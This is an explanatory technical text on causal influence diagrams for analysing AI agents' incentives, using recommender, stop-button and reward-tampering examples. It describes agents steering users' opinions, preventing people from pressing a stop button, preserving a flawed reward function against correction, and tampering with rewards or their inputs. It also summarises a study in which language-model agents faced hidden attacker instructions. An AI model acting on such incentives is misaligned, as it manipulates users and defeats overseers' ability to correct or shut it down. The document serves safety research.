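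Finally, $X$ is neither in $R$ nor upstream of any member of $R$, because either would put a directed path from $X$ to $D$ in the minimal reduction. An intervention on $X$ therefore leaves every requisite observation unchanged for every $\varepsilon$. The policy uses no other observations, so $D_x(\varepsilon) = D(\varepsilon)$. This optimal policy does not respond to $X$, so there is no response incentive on $X$. The proof in *Agent Incentives* uses the same argument, but builds the policy by modifying an existing optimal one.

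For completeness, suppose that the minimal reduction does have a path from $X$ through a requisite observation $W$ to the decision. The proof constructs a model in which $X$ works like the power switch of a sensor. In the simplest case, $W$ and the utility have a common cause $S$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The agent chooses $D$ from $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and

$$W = X \cdot S, \qquad U = S \cdot D.$$

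Normally $X = 1$, so the agent can infer $S$ from $W$, and every optimal policy chooses $D = S$ and earns 1. Under $do(X = 0)$, the agent sees $W = 0$ and learns nothing about $S$. Its decision is then independent of $S$, so the average of $S \cdot D_{X=0}$ is 0. Without the intervention, the average of $S \cdot D$ is 1, so $D_{X=0}$ must differ from $D$ for some $\varepsilon$, and there is a response incentive on $X$.

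If the path that makes $W$ requisite also contains colliders, the agent sees each collider or something downstream of it. The construction sets each collider equal to the product of the signs on either side, like the scrambled record above. The agent recovers the sign it needs by multiplying its observations together.

### Value of information

Value of information instead measures how much the agent's maximum expected utility would rise if it could see $X$ before deciding. Carey gives the example of a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing the result of a fair coin toss and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin raises the player's expected utility from 0.5 to 1, so its value of information is 0.5. To find out whether a graph admits positive value of information for $X$, we add an information link from $X$ to the decision and check whether $X$ is requisite in the new graph.

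A variable can have value of information without a response incentive. Carey and colleagues mention a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. The pilot would benefit from knowing the altitude but cannot respond to it.

Race in the grade example shows that a response incentive and value of information can each occur without the other. In the original design, the graph admits a response incentive on race but no value of information. The model already has the high school as an input, and race adds no information about the grade once the school is known. But if an applicant's race had been different, they might have attended a different school and received a different prediction.

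Suppose the university now removes the high school from the model's inputs. The response incentive on race disappears, because race no longer affects any of the inputs. But the graph now admits value of information for race, since a model given an applicant's race could use it to help infer the school. In this small diagram, the redesign also makes the model less accurate. The only remaining input is gender, which is useless for predicting grades, so the model can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone.

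*Agent Incentives* recommends checking value of information early, because a model may gain access to a sensitive attribute through unexpected correlations. For instance, if the university later added applicants' names to the model's inputs, and names were related to race, the path from race through name to the prediction would restore the response incentive. Similarly, if a platform tries to protect users' opinions by hiding them from its recommender, but those opinions have value of information, the recommender has an incentive to use any other input that reveals them.

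### Steering and monitoring at different times

A control incentive on $X$ requires a path from $D$ to $X$, and a response incentive requires a path from $X$ to $D$. The two paths would form a cycle, so no variable can have both incentives for the same decision. In the posts diagram, the agent can monitor only the original opinion $O$ and steer only the later opinion $X$. People would ordinarily call both "the user's opinion", but a designer has to check $O$ for a response incentive and $X$ for a control incentive.

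A recommender that shows a series of posts can both influence a user's opinion and respond to it, because it can choose later posts based on the opinion that earlier posts shaped. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the test for value of information to a class of diagrams with several decisions.

Steering can also substitute for monitoring. Suppose the recommender shows each user two posts, and only the second can earn a click. The user clicks if the second post matches the opinion they hold when they see it. As before, 30% of users start out partisan, and a partisan post makes any reader partisan. If the recommender cannot observe opinions, its best plan is to show everyone two partisan posts, which earns 1 click per user. Two neutral posts would earn 0.7. The recommender therefore has a control incentive on the user's opinion when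 it chooses the first post.

If the recommender can instead see each user's opinion before it chooses the second post, it can match every user without converting anyone. When it does, each user clicks regardless of the first post, so the first choice no longer comes with a control incentive. In this example, hiding a fragile variable from the agent gives it a reason to steer that variable. Carey and colleagues quote a related worry from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that reinforcement learning on social media changes people in ways that make them more predictable.

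### The posts example

The diagram of the original single-post example admits a response incentive on $O$. The agent sees $O$, and this information link stays in the minimal reduction because the path $O \to X \to U$ is open given the post.

The model itself has no such incentive. Its only optimal policy shows everyone a partisan post, so changing a user's original opinion would never change the decision. An agent that could not see $O$ could follow the same policy and earn the same 0.70 clicks per user. The original opinion is of no use to the agent because the partisan post overwrites it.

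This changes under the predicted-clicks objective, where the best policy shows partisan posts to partisans and neutral posts to moderates, and earns 0.56. Without seeing $O$, the agent would earn 0.50 by showing everyone neutral posts or 0.42 by showing everyone partisan posts, so the observation adds 0.06 per user. There is a response incentive on the original opinion because the best policy is the only optimal one, and it would switch from a neutral post to a partisan one if an intervention made a moderate user partisan from the start.

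| Objective | Best result if the agent sees $O$ | Best result if it does not | Control incentive on the later opinion | Response incentive on the original opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.70 | 0.70 | yes | no |
| Predicted clicks | 0.56 | 0.50 | no | yes |

An agent that cannot gain by changing users' opinions has to take them as given, so it benefits from knowing what they are. The designers wanted a recommender like this because it matches its posts to what users already think. But for a designer who considers any tracking of political opinions harmful, removing the incentive to change opinions creates a new problem, because the agent now has an incentive to track them.

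Blocking the agent's direct view of $O$ might not remove the response incentive on $O$. Suppose the agent could also read the click model's estimate of the user's opinion. This estimate contains everything about $O$ that matters to the reward, so the direct link from $O$ to the decision would become nonrequisite and drop out of the minimal reduction. The graph would still admit a response incentive on $O$, because $O$ influences the estimate, which influences the decision.

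### Monitoring who is easily swayed

Monitoring is more dangerous when the agent can use it to learn which users it can steer. Suppose the agent's objective is actual clicks, and a partisan post converts only 40% of moderates. The rest stay moderate and click on the post with probability 0.3.

If the agent sees only the original opinion, a partisan post averages $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.46$ clicks from a moderate, fewer than the 0.5 from a neutral post. The agent therefore shows moderates neutral posts, converts nobody and gets 0.56 clicks per user. It has no control incentive on opinions, since users click on neutral posts at the same rate whatever their opinion.

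If the agent can also see which moderates are easily swayed, it shows partisan posts to exactly those moderates. Its clicks rise only from 0.56 to 0.616 per user, but it now converts 28% of all users. The agent has a response incentive on susceptibility and a control incentive on the opinions of susceptible users. The control incentive arises here because the agent sees more, whereas in the two-post example it arose because the agent saw less, so a designer cannot assume that letting an agent see more, or less, is generally safer. Language models that single out susceptible users show a similar pattern.

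The predicted-clicks objective removes this danger in the example. Susceptibility affects only the later opinion, which no longer has a path to the reward. The observation is therefore nonrequisite, and no model with that graph has a response incentive on susceptibility. This conclusion depends on the agent already seeing the original opinion. If the agent did not see it, and partisans were more often susceptible than moderates, susceptibility would be a useful clue to a user's opinion, so the agent might monitor it.

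### When designers want a response

A missing response incentive is sometimes the problem. Carey discusses agents that should shut down when a person tells them to, which requires their decisions to respond to the instruction.

An agent that can see a stop button may still have no reason to obey it. Suppose the recommender can see whether someone has pressed the button, but its reward depends only on clicks and the button has no connection to what users think. The button is then nonrequisite, so some optimal policy ignores it. To give the agent a reason to stop, the designer could add an arrow from the button to the reward, for example by imposing a large penalty for any post the agent shows after someone has pressed the button.

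But the new arrow can create a control incentive for earlier decisions. If an earlier post can affect whether someone presses the button, there is now a path from that post through the button to the reward. An agent could reliably obey the button and still have a reason to keep people from pressing it. A response incentive also does not guarantee obedience, because the definition requires only that the decision change. An agent that always did the opposite of its instructions would satisfy it too.

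Designers also want agents to respond to users' actual needs. The calorie recommender in Everitt and colleagues' example should adapt to its user's activity, which it estimates from a fitness tracker's step count. Every path from activity to the recommendation passes through the step count, so the graph admits a response incentive on the step count too. An optimal agent that changes its advice when the user takes up running could also change it when the user shakes the tracker.

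The direction of the arrows matters here too. A diagram with an arrow from step count to activity could fit the same data, but activity would then have no path to the decision and would fail the test. *Agent Incentives* includes a pair of diagrams that differ in this way to show that identifying response incentives, like identifying control incentives, requires a causally correct graph.

### Protected attributes

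A response incentive on a protected attribute such as race is related to *counterfactual fairness*, a standard that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair if, for people with a given attribute and given observations, the probability of each decision would have been the same had their attribute been different. *Agent Incentives* proves that all optimal policies violate this standard if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy does not respond to the attribute, and that policy is fair. Conversely, suppose some optimal policy is fair. It may randomise, but changing the attribute cannot change which decisions it might make. If we put all possible decisions in a fixed order and always take the first of those it might make, we get an optimal policy that does not respond to the attribute. The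 theorem distinguishes unfairness that an objective rewards from unfairness that is merely possible. In the original grade example, the predictor could treat applicants differently by gender, but this would not improve its performance, whereas the graph allows causal models in which every optimal policy is unfair with respect to race.

Some critics consider counterfactual fairness too strict, because an attribute may affect a decision through a feature that is legitimate to use. Carey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that predicts car accidents from marital status and home address. Race affects where people live, and the address affects how many accidents get recorded. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on race, but no value of information, since race adds nothing to the prediction once the address is known. Age also affects accidents, but the model has no information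 about it, so the graph admits value of information for age but no response incentive.

Everitt and colleagues proposed using value of information to detect whether a model has an incentive to infer a protected attribute. Carey and colleagues suggest treating an attribute as a concern only if it has both value of information and a response incentive. Neither race nor age has both, so the accident model passes this combined test.

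That result is hard to accept for race. The example assumes that the address affects only how many accidents get recorded, not how many happen. The combined test therefore passes a model that rates people as riskier drivers because of where they live, even when their race influenced where they live and they have no more accidents than anyone else.

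## How to draw the diagram for a system that will be trained

Both incentive tests take the diagram as given, so a mistake in it can make the prediction wrong. Before training, the designer has no behaviour to check the diagram against, so they have to base the arrows on the system's code and on what people know about the world it will act in.

### Choosing the arrows

The designer decides what the recommender observes and what goes into its reward, so the information links and most of the arrows into the utility node can be read from the code. *Agent Incentives* points out that this partly solves a problem common to all causal models, that someone has to know the causal structure. But the code does not show how a post affects its reader, so an arrow such as $D \to X$ needs other evidence.

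Logs of past behaviour may not provide that evidence. The version of the earlier posts diagram without the arrow $X \to U$ fitted the same data as the original. It also meets David Heckerman and Ross Shachter's older standard for causal influence diagrams, which requires only that every variable the decision affects lie downstream of the decision.

The older standard becomes strict enough if every node also has its own decision pointing into it, as though someone could set that variable directly. A designer can use this to check each arrow. Suppose a friend talks a reader out of a partisan opinion they just got from a post. If the reader would then be less likely to click, the diagram needs an arrow from opinion to click, even if no such reader appears in the logs.

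When the evidence is unclear, drawing the arrow is usually safer. An extra arrow cannot break an existing path, so it can only add to the control incentives that the graph admits. This also holds for response incentives, except that an extra information link can hide one. In the earlier example with easily swayed users, the test could wrongly rule out a response incentive on susceptibility if the designer drew a link from the original opinion but the finished system had to infer opinions from other signals.

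Missing nodes cause similar errors. Because the exogenous variables of a SCIM are independent, the diagram has to include anything that influences two of its variables. Suppose a recommender cannot see opinions but does see the time of day, which the designer considers irrelevant. If students read late at night and are more often partisan, the time of day is a clue to a user's opinion. Without a node for whether the user is a student, the time of day would look nonrequisite, and the designer would wrongly conclude that the recommender has no incentive to respond to it. The control incentive test would give the same result with or without that node, because it uses only paths that lead away from the decision, and the choice of post does not affect who is a student.

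### How the path through opinions can return

The predicted-clicks objective removes the control incentive on the later opinion only if the click model describes how the user would respond with their original opinion, which is easy to get wrong.

Suppose the platform fits the click model to a log of original opinions, posts and actual clicks. In the posts example, moderates who see a partisan post become partisan before they decide whether to click, so they click 70% of the time in the log. The model learns a click probability of 0.7 for moderates shown a partisan post, instead of 0.3. Predicted clicks now equal actual clicks under every policy, and the best policy again converts every moderate. The graph still has no path from the post through the later opinion to the reward, because nothing the agent does changes the click model. The conversions are therefore formally a side effect, even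 though exactly the posts that cause them receive the highest reward.

*Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the platform offered it on its own. This keeps the influence of earlier posts out of the prediction. This method would not help in the posts example, where a single post changes its reader's opinion before the click.

The path itself returns if the platform keeps the model up to date. Suppose the model has the correct click rates for each opinion, but the platform updates it with the user's current opinion before every new post. The reward for the first post then depends on the original opinion, while the reward for the second depends on the opinion that the first post left behind. A designer who drew only one round would miss the path

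$$D_1 \to X_1 \to M_2 \to R_2,$$

where $M_2$ is the updated click model and $R_2$ is the reward in the second round.

For a user who starts out moderate, a neutral post earns 0.5 in every round. A partisan post earns 0.3 in the first round, but it makes the user partisan, so partisan posts earn 0.7 in each later round.

| Number of rounds | Total reward from neutral posts | Total reward from partisan posts |
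|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

With three or more rounds, the agent does best by converting the user immediately. Updating the model here gives the agent a reason to change the user, though engineers would normally want the updates because they keep the model's predictions accurate.

### Dividing the state into robust and fragile parts

Most reinforcement learning systems act many times, and researchers usually describe their tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). At each step of an MDP, the agent sees the current state and acts. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward.

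Farquhar and colleagues divide the state at step $t$ into a fragile part $Z_t$ and a robust part $S_t$, which contains everything else. The agent observes both parts and its latest reward before it takes the action $A_t$. The action can affect both parts of the next state, and each part can affect the other at the next step. The reward can depend on the action and on both parts of the state, before and after the action.

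Drawing the steps separately reveals paths that a single-step diagram would hide. Even if the reward ignores the fragile part, the agent can have a control incentive on it through

$$A_0 \to Z_1 \to S_2 \to R_2.$$

For example, a post may change a user's opinion, which affects how often the user returns, and the reward may count visits. The agent can also affect the fragile part indirectly. If loyal users read more posts and so change their opinions faster, there is a path $A_0 \to S_1 \to Z_2$ even if no single post affects opinions directly.

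Leaving out arrows gives special cases of this diagram, and each case needs a justification. According to Farquhar and colleagues, work on reward tampering, where the fragile part is the specification of the reward function, often assumes that this part cannot directly influence the rest of the state.

If the agent cannot see the whole state, the designer can split each part again into what the agent observes and what it does not. Any arrow that pointed to $Z_t$ then points to both halves, and only the observed half has an information link to the action. The control incentive test still applies to the unobserved half, because an agent can influence a variable without observing it.

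### Fixing the later decisions

An MDP has a decision at every step, so Farquhar and colleagues consider one action at a time and assume that all later actions follow the policy the agent currently expects to use. The later actions then become ordinary nodes with known functions, so the single-decision tests apply.

*Agent Incentives* also mentions the option of treating the choice of an entire policy as one decision. The control incentive test works on such a diagram, but the response incentive test cannot show what individual actions depend on, because the agent chooses the policy before it observes anything.

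As with the combination lock, the assumed policy can affect whether there is an incentive. Consider the first post shown to a moderate user in the updated click model over three rounds. If the agent will match its later posts to the user's opinion, a partisan first post leads to a total reward of 1.7 and a neutral one to 1.5, so the agent converts the user. If the agent will show neutral posts in both later rounds whatever the user thinks, a partisan first post leads to a total of 1.3. The user's opinion then doesn't affect the later rewards, so there is no control incentive at the first post.

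Carey distinguishes four degrees of incentive for a decision in a sequence. The incentive may exist under every policy for the other decisions, under every policy that is optimal overall, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy of any kind. Each of these implies the next. In the three-round example, the first post has a control incentive under every optimal policy, but not under the policy that makes the later posts neutral. The optimal policies matter most for a fully trained system. The agent may follow many others during training, so a designer concerned about that period should also check for incentives under non-optimal policies.

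### What is proved for several decisions

If the other decisions are treated as chance events, the single-decision path tests can rule out all four degrees of incentive. When a path exists, the policy that produces the incentive might not be optimal, so the tests may flag incentives that no fully trained agent would have.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* gives a sharper test for value of information. The test covers diagrams whose decisions can be ordered so that the agent can choose the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This condition, called solubility, always holds if the agent remembers all its past observations and decisions. It can also hold if the agent forgets some of them, as long as what it forgets no longer matters.

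For example, suppose one module of a recommender receives the user's opinion and picks a post, and a separate module writes the headline. If the headline module receives neither the opinion nor the post, the best headline depends on the first module's rule for picking posts, so the diagram is insoluble. Giving the headline module only the post would not fix this, because what can be inferred from the post about the user's opinion also depends on that rule. The diagram becomes soluble if the headline module receives both the post and the opinion.

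The test removes nonrequisite information links one at a time. Removing one link can make another nonrequisite, so the process repeats until only requisite links remain. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen showed in 2000 that the order of removal does not affect the result, and that a removed link never carries useful information. The 2022 paper proves the converse, that each remaining link from a chance node carries useful information in at least one model.

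The proof is harder than for a single decision because the agent may not need information at an earlier decision if it can get it at a later one. Suppose the agent earns a point if its final decision $D'$ equals a random bit $X$. The agent could observe $X$ at an earlier decision $D$ and pass it on, but this is unnecessary if it can observe $X$ at $D'$. The proof therefore constructs a task in which $X$ is useful only at $D$. The environment draws a string of random bits, and at $D$ the agent picks the position of one bit to reveal at $D'$. At $D'$, it must name a position and state the bit there. It earns one point if the bit is correct and another if the position matches $X$. Since the agent knows only the revealed bit at $D'$, it can guarantee both points only if it observes $X$ at $D$ and picks the matching position. The full proof extends this idea to any number of decisions by linking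 such tasks in a tree.

The theorem does not cover observations of the agent's own past decisions. Suppose an agent makes two decisions and earns a reward only if they match. In the graph, the first decision is a requisite observation for the second, but the agent can choose the same option for both in advance, so it gains nothing from observing the first.

There is still no complete test for insoluble diagrams. In a chapter of Carey's 2024 thesis, Carey, Sanghack Lee and Robin Evans take a step towards one. They prove that, for one class of these diagrams, observations that the strongest existing test could not rule out are useful in some model. Systems made of separately trained modules may often be insoluble, since the modules don't necessarily share information. A designer can still analyse such a system one module at a time, treating the others as chance events, but this will produce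 some false alarms.

### How far ahead the agent looks

An agent that values only the current step can lack an incentive that a more far-sighted agent has. With the updated click model, the reward for a post depends on the opinion the user held before reading it. If the agent values only that reward, no path leads from the post through the changed opinion to utility. The path through the updated model exists when the agent also values the next round.

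A short horizon works only when the change comes too late to affect the current reward. In the original posts example, the reader's opinion changes before the click, so even an agent that acts once and ignores the future has a control incentive. A designer who relies on a short horizon therefore has to know how quickly the fragile variable responds and how long each step lasts. If one step covers a day of posts, the agent may be able to change a user's opinion in the morning and benefit in the evening. The training method in *MONA* combines a short horizon with an overseer's approval of each step.

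Many learning systems have no fixed horizon but discount later rewards, multiplying each further step's reward by another factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If the rounds with the updated click model continue forever, converting a moderate user at once beats leaving them moderate when

$$0.3 + \frac{0.7\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma},$$

which simplifies to $\gamma > 0.5$. The graph is the same for $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, although only the agent with the higher value converts anyone. Both agents have a control incentive, because the user's opinion affects their later rewards. Only at $\gamma = 0$ do the later rewards drop out of the diagram, and the path with them.

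Ordinary influence diagrams have no separate node for the discount factor. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) proposes a related class of models, partly for use in economics, in which a causal model of decisions repeats over time and includes a discount variable. These models can represent consumers who become more or less patient. A discount variable would also be useful for a system whose horizon can change, because a diagram drawn for its shortest horizon would omit paths that matter at a longer one.

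### Choosing the decision-maker

Two designers who agree on every physical fact about a system can still draw diagrams with different incentives. Carey gives an example based on Q-learning, a method that learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the whole learner as the agent, its utility is the actual reward. The action affects the next state, which affects the reward, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the next state. If we instead draw only the component that picks the action as the agent, its utility is the estimate. The estimate depends on the current state and the action but not on the next state, so any influence on the next state is only a side effect in this diagram.

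The machine is the same in both cases, and Carey warns that its influence on the next state could be just as finely tuned to the objective. The same problem arises with the click model fitted to actual clicks. A Q-learner trained on the posts example would learn an estimate of 0.7 for showing a partisan post to a moderate, because conversion had produced the clicks it learned from. A diagram that begins after the estimates are complete leaves out the training through which conversions affected them.

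Farquhar and colleagues infer an agent's incentives from the model in which training makes the agent optimal. By that standard, the diagram of the whole Q-learner is the right one, because training pushes the estimates towards the rewards that follow. The standard is harder to apply when more than one process shapes the system.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied such a case in 2020. They used the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a learner changing the distribution of its own future data. In their recommender simulation, each neural network learns by gradient descent to predict which topics the current users will like. This objective is myopic because it doesn't reward a network for making future users easier to predict. But the simulation also uses population-based training, which periodically copies the best-performing networks over the worst. A network can therefore survive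 because its earlier recommendations made its users more predictable.

The updated click model shows how this can happen. Suppose one learner shows partisan posts to partisans and neutral posts to moderates, while another shows everyone partisan posts. As before, 30% of users start out partisan. In the first round, the matching learner earns 0.56 per user and the other earns 0.42, so a myopic objective favours matching. Over ten rounds, the matching learner earns 5.6 and the other earns 6.72. If the developers compare the learners every ten rounds, they will keep the one that converts moderates, even though neither learner's objective rewards converting them. The same could happen without automated selection if a company compares versions of its recommender over a month and keeps the one with the most clicks.

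The designer can show this in a diagram by drawing the selection of a learner as the decision and the learner's performance over the whole interval as the utility. A path then leads from the selected learner, through its posts and the users' changed opinions, to its later performance.

Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments. At each step, users click with a probability that depends on their type and the article. Those who click become more loyal, so they appear more often, and all users become slightly more interested in what they have seen. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, with selection every 10, and the published results are averages over 100 runs. By default, the recommenders gradually encouraged predictable users to use the platform more and to develop even more predictable tastes. To test path-specific objectives in this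 environment, Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used for selection.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different environment at every step, so that the benefit of changing users goes to the next learner. In the invented example, suppose ten learners rotate through ten groups of users for ten rounds, and only one learner shows everyone partisan posts. That learner meets a fresh group each time and earns 0.42 per user per round, or 4.2 in total. The matching learner that follows it finds users who are already partisan in nine of the ten rounds and earns 6.86, so selection now works against the learner that converts people.

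Farquhar and colleagues find two weaknesses in the method. The learners return to the same environments after a fixed number of steps, so a learner can still benefit from its earlier influence, and the method only weakens the incentive. The environments also become less alike after the start, so the method works poorly when decisions have effects over many steps.

In their rerun, context swapping reduced the change in users' preferences at first but increased it by the end. They attribute this to the variety of environments, which slowed learning early on but eventually made the recommenders more accurate. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, which in this simulation makes their preferences change faster. Recommenders that chose articles at random also changed preferences somewhat. The amount of change is therefore a poor measure of whether a control incentive is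 present.

Carey cites a proposal that could make the choice of decision-maker less arbitrary. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A designer could test for this by making partisan posts less attractive, repeating the training and seeing whether the recommender chooses different posts. If it does, the choice of post is a decision. If the designer instead changed only how the reward counts clicks, users would presumably respond to a given post as before, so their clicks would not count as the recommender's decision.

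For a system like Krueger and colleagues' recommender, the result should depend on which processes the experiment includes. A network with fixed weights would not adapt to anything. A network that learns by gradient descent should adapt if the current click rates change, but not if posts start to have a different effect on *future* users. If the experiment also includes selection, the population could adapt to that change too. The designer would therefore have to repeat the selection as well as the learning to find out whether anything in the system is optimising its long-term effect on users. Carey cautions that approaches like that of Kenton and colleagues still depend on which variables the modeller treats as physical quantities and which as the mechanisms that relate them.

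### Software and diagrams drawn by language models

PyCID, an open-source Python library released in 2021, lets designers build causal influence diagrams and analyse them automatically. Its test for value of information originally handled only one decision, but the library now includes the test for soluble diagrams. Such software prevents errors in applying the tests, but it will still misidentify the incentives if the designer draws the wrong arrows.

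Language models can now draw the diagrams themselves. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) used language models as agents that control a phone or run code, and had them build a diagram of each task before acting on it. The model adds nodes and arrows by calling functions built on PyCID, and another function checks for structural faults such as cycles or disconnected parts. The program then converts the diagram into text and adds it to the agent's prompt, with instructions to consider the consequences of each action. After each step, the model can revise the diagram with new information.

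In one test, a user asked an agent to share their most recent message, which contained a verification code. The agent whose diagram included a utility node for privacy violations asked for the user's consent first. An agent with an ordinary safety prompt noted that it should not share sensitive information, then shared the message anyway.

Hahm and colleagues tested four language models from 2024 on three benchmarks. With GPT-4o, the method raised the refusal rate on risky phone tasks to 80%, which was 54 percentage points higher than with an existing safety prompt. On a set of 4,050 risky coding tasks, refusals rose from 31% to 47%, and the attack success rate fell from 54% to 42%. The improvement was 13 points on AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly harmful requests, which the agents already refused more often.

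With this method, each action cost about three times as much as with the simpler prompts, so some of the improvement might come from the extra computation rather than the diagram. Some agents also completed fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for consent before reading text messages.

Revising the diagram mattered most when the danger was not visible at the start. The table shows the results for GPT-4o with and without revision.

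| Benchmark | Refusals, diagram fixed | Refusals, diagram revised | Cost per action, fixed | Cost per action, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks | 37.1% | 80.0% | $0.010 | $0.027 |
| Coding tasks | 46.4% | 46.9% | $0.005 | $0.010 |
| AgentHarm | 85.2% | 86.9% | $0.005 | $0.011 |

In the coding tasks, the initial request usually contains the harmful code, so the first diagram can include the danger. On a phone, the agent may discover the danger only after opening a message. For instance, one user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, which turned out to be part of a planned theft.

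These results do not show that the diagrams were causally correct, because the checking function would accept a diagram with a missing or reversed arrow as long as it had no structural fault. Another limitation is that the diagrams' utility nodes represent goals that the agent *should* consider, such as protecting privacy. To predict an agent's incentives, a designer needs utility nodes that represent the objective that training rewards.

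Revising the diagram during the task also lets other people influence it. Hahm and colleagues tested the agents on ten tasks in which a message or post contained an attacker's hidden instructions. With a diagram, GPT-4o resisted seven of these attacks, compared with one under the safety prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted only one and Qwen2.5-72B three, and both models sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the attacker's text.

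## Reward functions and reward inputs as fragile variables

In the posts example, the fragile variable is a person's opinion, but it can also be part of the system that produces the reward. A reward function is usually a computer program that takes its inputs from cameras, logs or human ratings. An agent acting in the same world may be able to alter the program or distort what the cameras record.

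A penalty for such tampering is unenforceable in the sense explained earlier. If the designers subtract 100 points for rewriting the reward function, a robot can rewrite it to omit the penalty and return 1,000 points at every step.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to identify which agent designs create an incentive to change the reward function or its inputs.

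### Two unwanted paths to the reward

Besides the action $A_t$, their model has five nodes for each step $t$. $S_t$ is the state of the world, and $O_t$ is the observation of it that both the agent and the reward function receive. $C_t$ describes how states turn into observations, so for a robot it would include the condition of the camera. $F_t$ is the reward function, and $R_t$ is the reward. $O_t$ depends on $S_t$ and $C_t$, and $R_t$ depends on $O_t$ and $F_t$. Each action can affect $S_{t+1}$, $C_{t+1}$ and $F_{t+1}$.

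The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the state, along $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. But two other paths also lead from the action to the reward:

$$A_1 \to F_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to C_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

The path through $F_2$ allows *reward function tampering*, and the path through $C_2$ allows *reward-input tampering*. A self-driving car would tamper with its reward input if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination and then stopped driving.

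The diagram therefore admits a control incentive on both $F_2$ and $C_2$, but it does not show which kinds of influence are improper. There is no problem with a robot changing what its camera shows by turning its head, or with it visiting its user, which may lead to its reward function being corrected. Everitt and colleagues count an influence as tampering only if it breaks conditions that the designers were relying on, for example that the agent does not rewrite the function or avoid the person who updates it. Designers have to list these conditions themselves. Tampering also differs from exploiting a badly written reward function, which an agent can do without interfering with the function or its inputs.

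The paper's running example is a grid in which a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The designers intend the diamond number to be $+1$ and the rock number to be $-1$, but the robot starts with the signs reversed. If it steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both numbers. Each number also has its own tile, and stepping on that tile flips the number's sign. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the intended and initial reward functions both give a reward of 0. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both numbers to $+1$, which raises the reward for the same pair to 2, and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

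### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, an idea Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. At step 1, the agent predicts the states each plan would lead to and scores all of them with $F_1$. This replaces the arrow $F_2 \to R_2$ with $F_1 \to R_2$, and does the same for later rewards. Since $F_1$ is set before the agent acts, no action can change it.

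A new reward function would still take over the agent's later decisions, though. If $F_1$ rewards rocks and a correction makes $F_2$ reward diamonds, the agent may push rocks into the goal area and then spend the following steps taking them out again. An agent whose planning anticipates this has a longer path to consider:

$$A_1 \to F_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The agent can get more of what $F_1$ rewards by making sure that $F_1$ is still in use at step 2. In the gridworld, this agent leaves the two number tiles alone, but it also walks around the user and keeps gathering rocks. It now has an incentive to preserve the reward function, including its mistakes, rather than to corrupt it.

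The agent can instead plan as though $F_1$ would choose all later actions too. This removes the arrow $F_2 \to A_2$ from its planning problem, leaving no path through $F_2$. In the gridworld, the robot takes the direct route from its starting point, which crosses the user's tile. The user corrects its reward function, and it gathers diamonds from then on. It would have accepted a harmful update just as readily, because it has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning agents may plan this way by default, while agents using some versions of SARSA, a related learning method, may anticipate changes to their reward function.

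Both results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other parties can read the function and cooperate only with agents whose goals they like, there is an arrow from $F_2$ to the state, and the agent has a reason to change $F_2$ to gain their cooperation. The results also assume that each function scores only states of the world, not later reward functions.

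### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

An agent that ignores future corrections cannot prepare for them. It might fill the goal area with rocks that it could have left alone if it had considered that it might be wrong. A designer can avoid this by defining the reward with the function the user intends, $F_*$, which no action can change. The agent never sees $F_*$, but it receives data about the function, such as the user's corrections, and maximises the reward it expects given those data. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning.

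Here the arrow $F_* \to R_t$ replaces $F_t \to R_t$. The data can affect the reward only by informing the agent's later actions, so the agent's remaining incentive is to make the data more informative. In the gridworld, the agent visits the user as soon as possible, as the designers would hope. With a real person, the same incentive could lead it to extract answers by force.

The agent also has to know how the data relate to $F_*$. It cannot learn this from experience, because it never observes $F_*$, so the designers have to specify it. If they assume users always act more or less rationally, the agent may misread a choice it has manipulated. If they place too little trust in corrections, the agent may dismiss a correction that is right.

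Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define exactly when a learning process is beyond the agent's influence. Let $h$ be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $\mu$ stand for the environment it might be in. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule $\eta$, giving the probability of each reward function $R$ in each environment, such that

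$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

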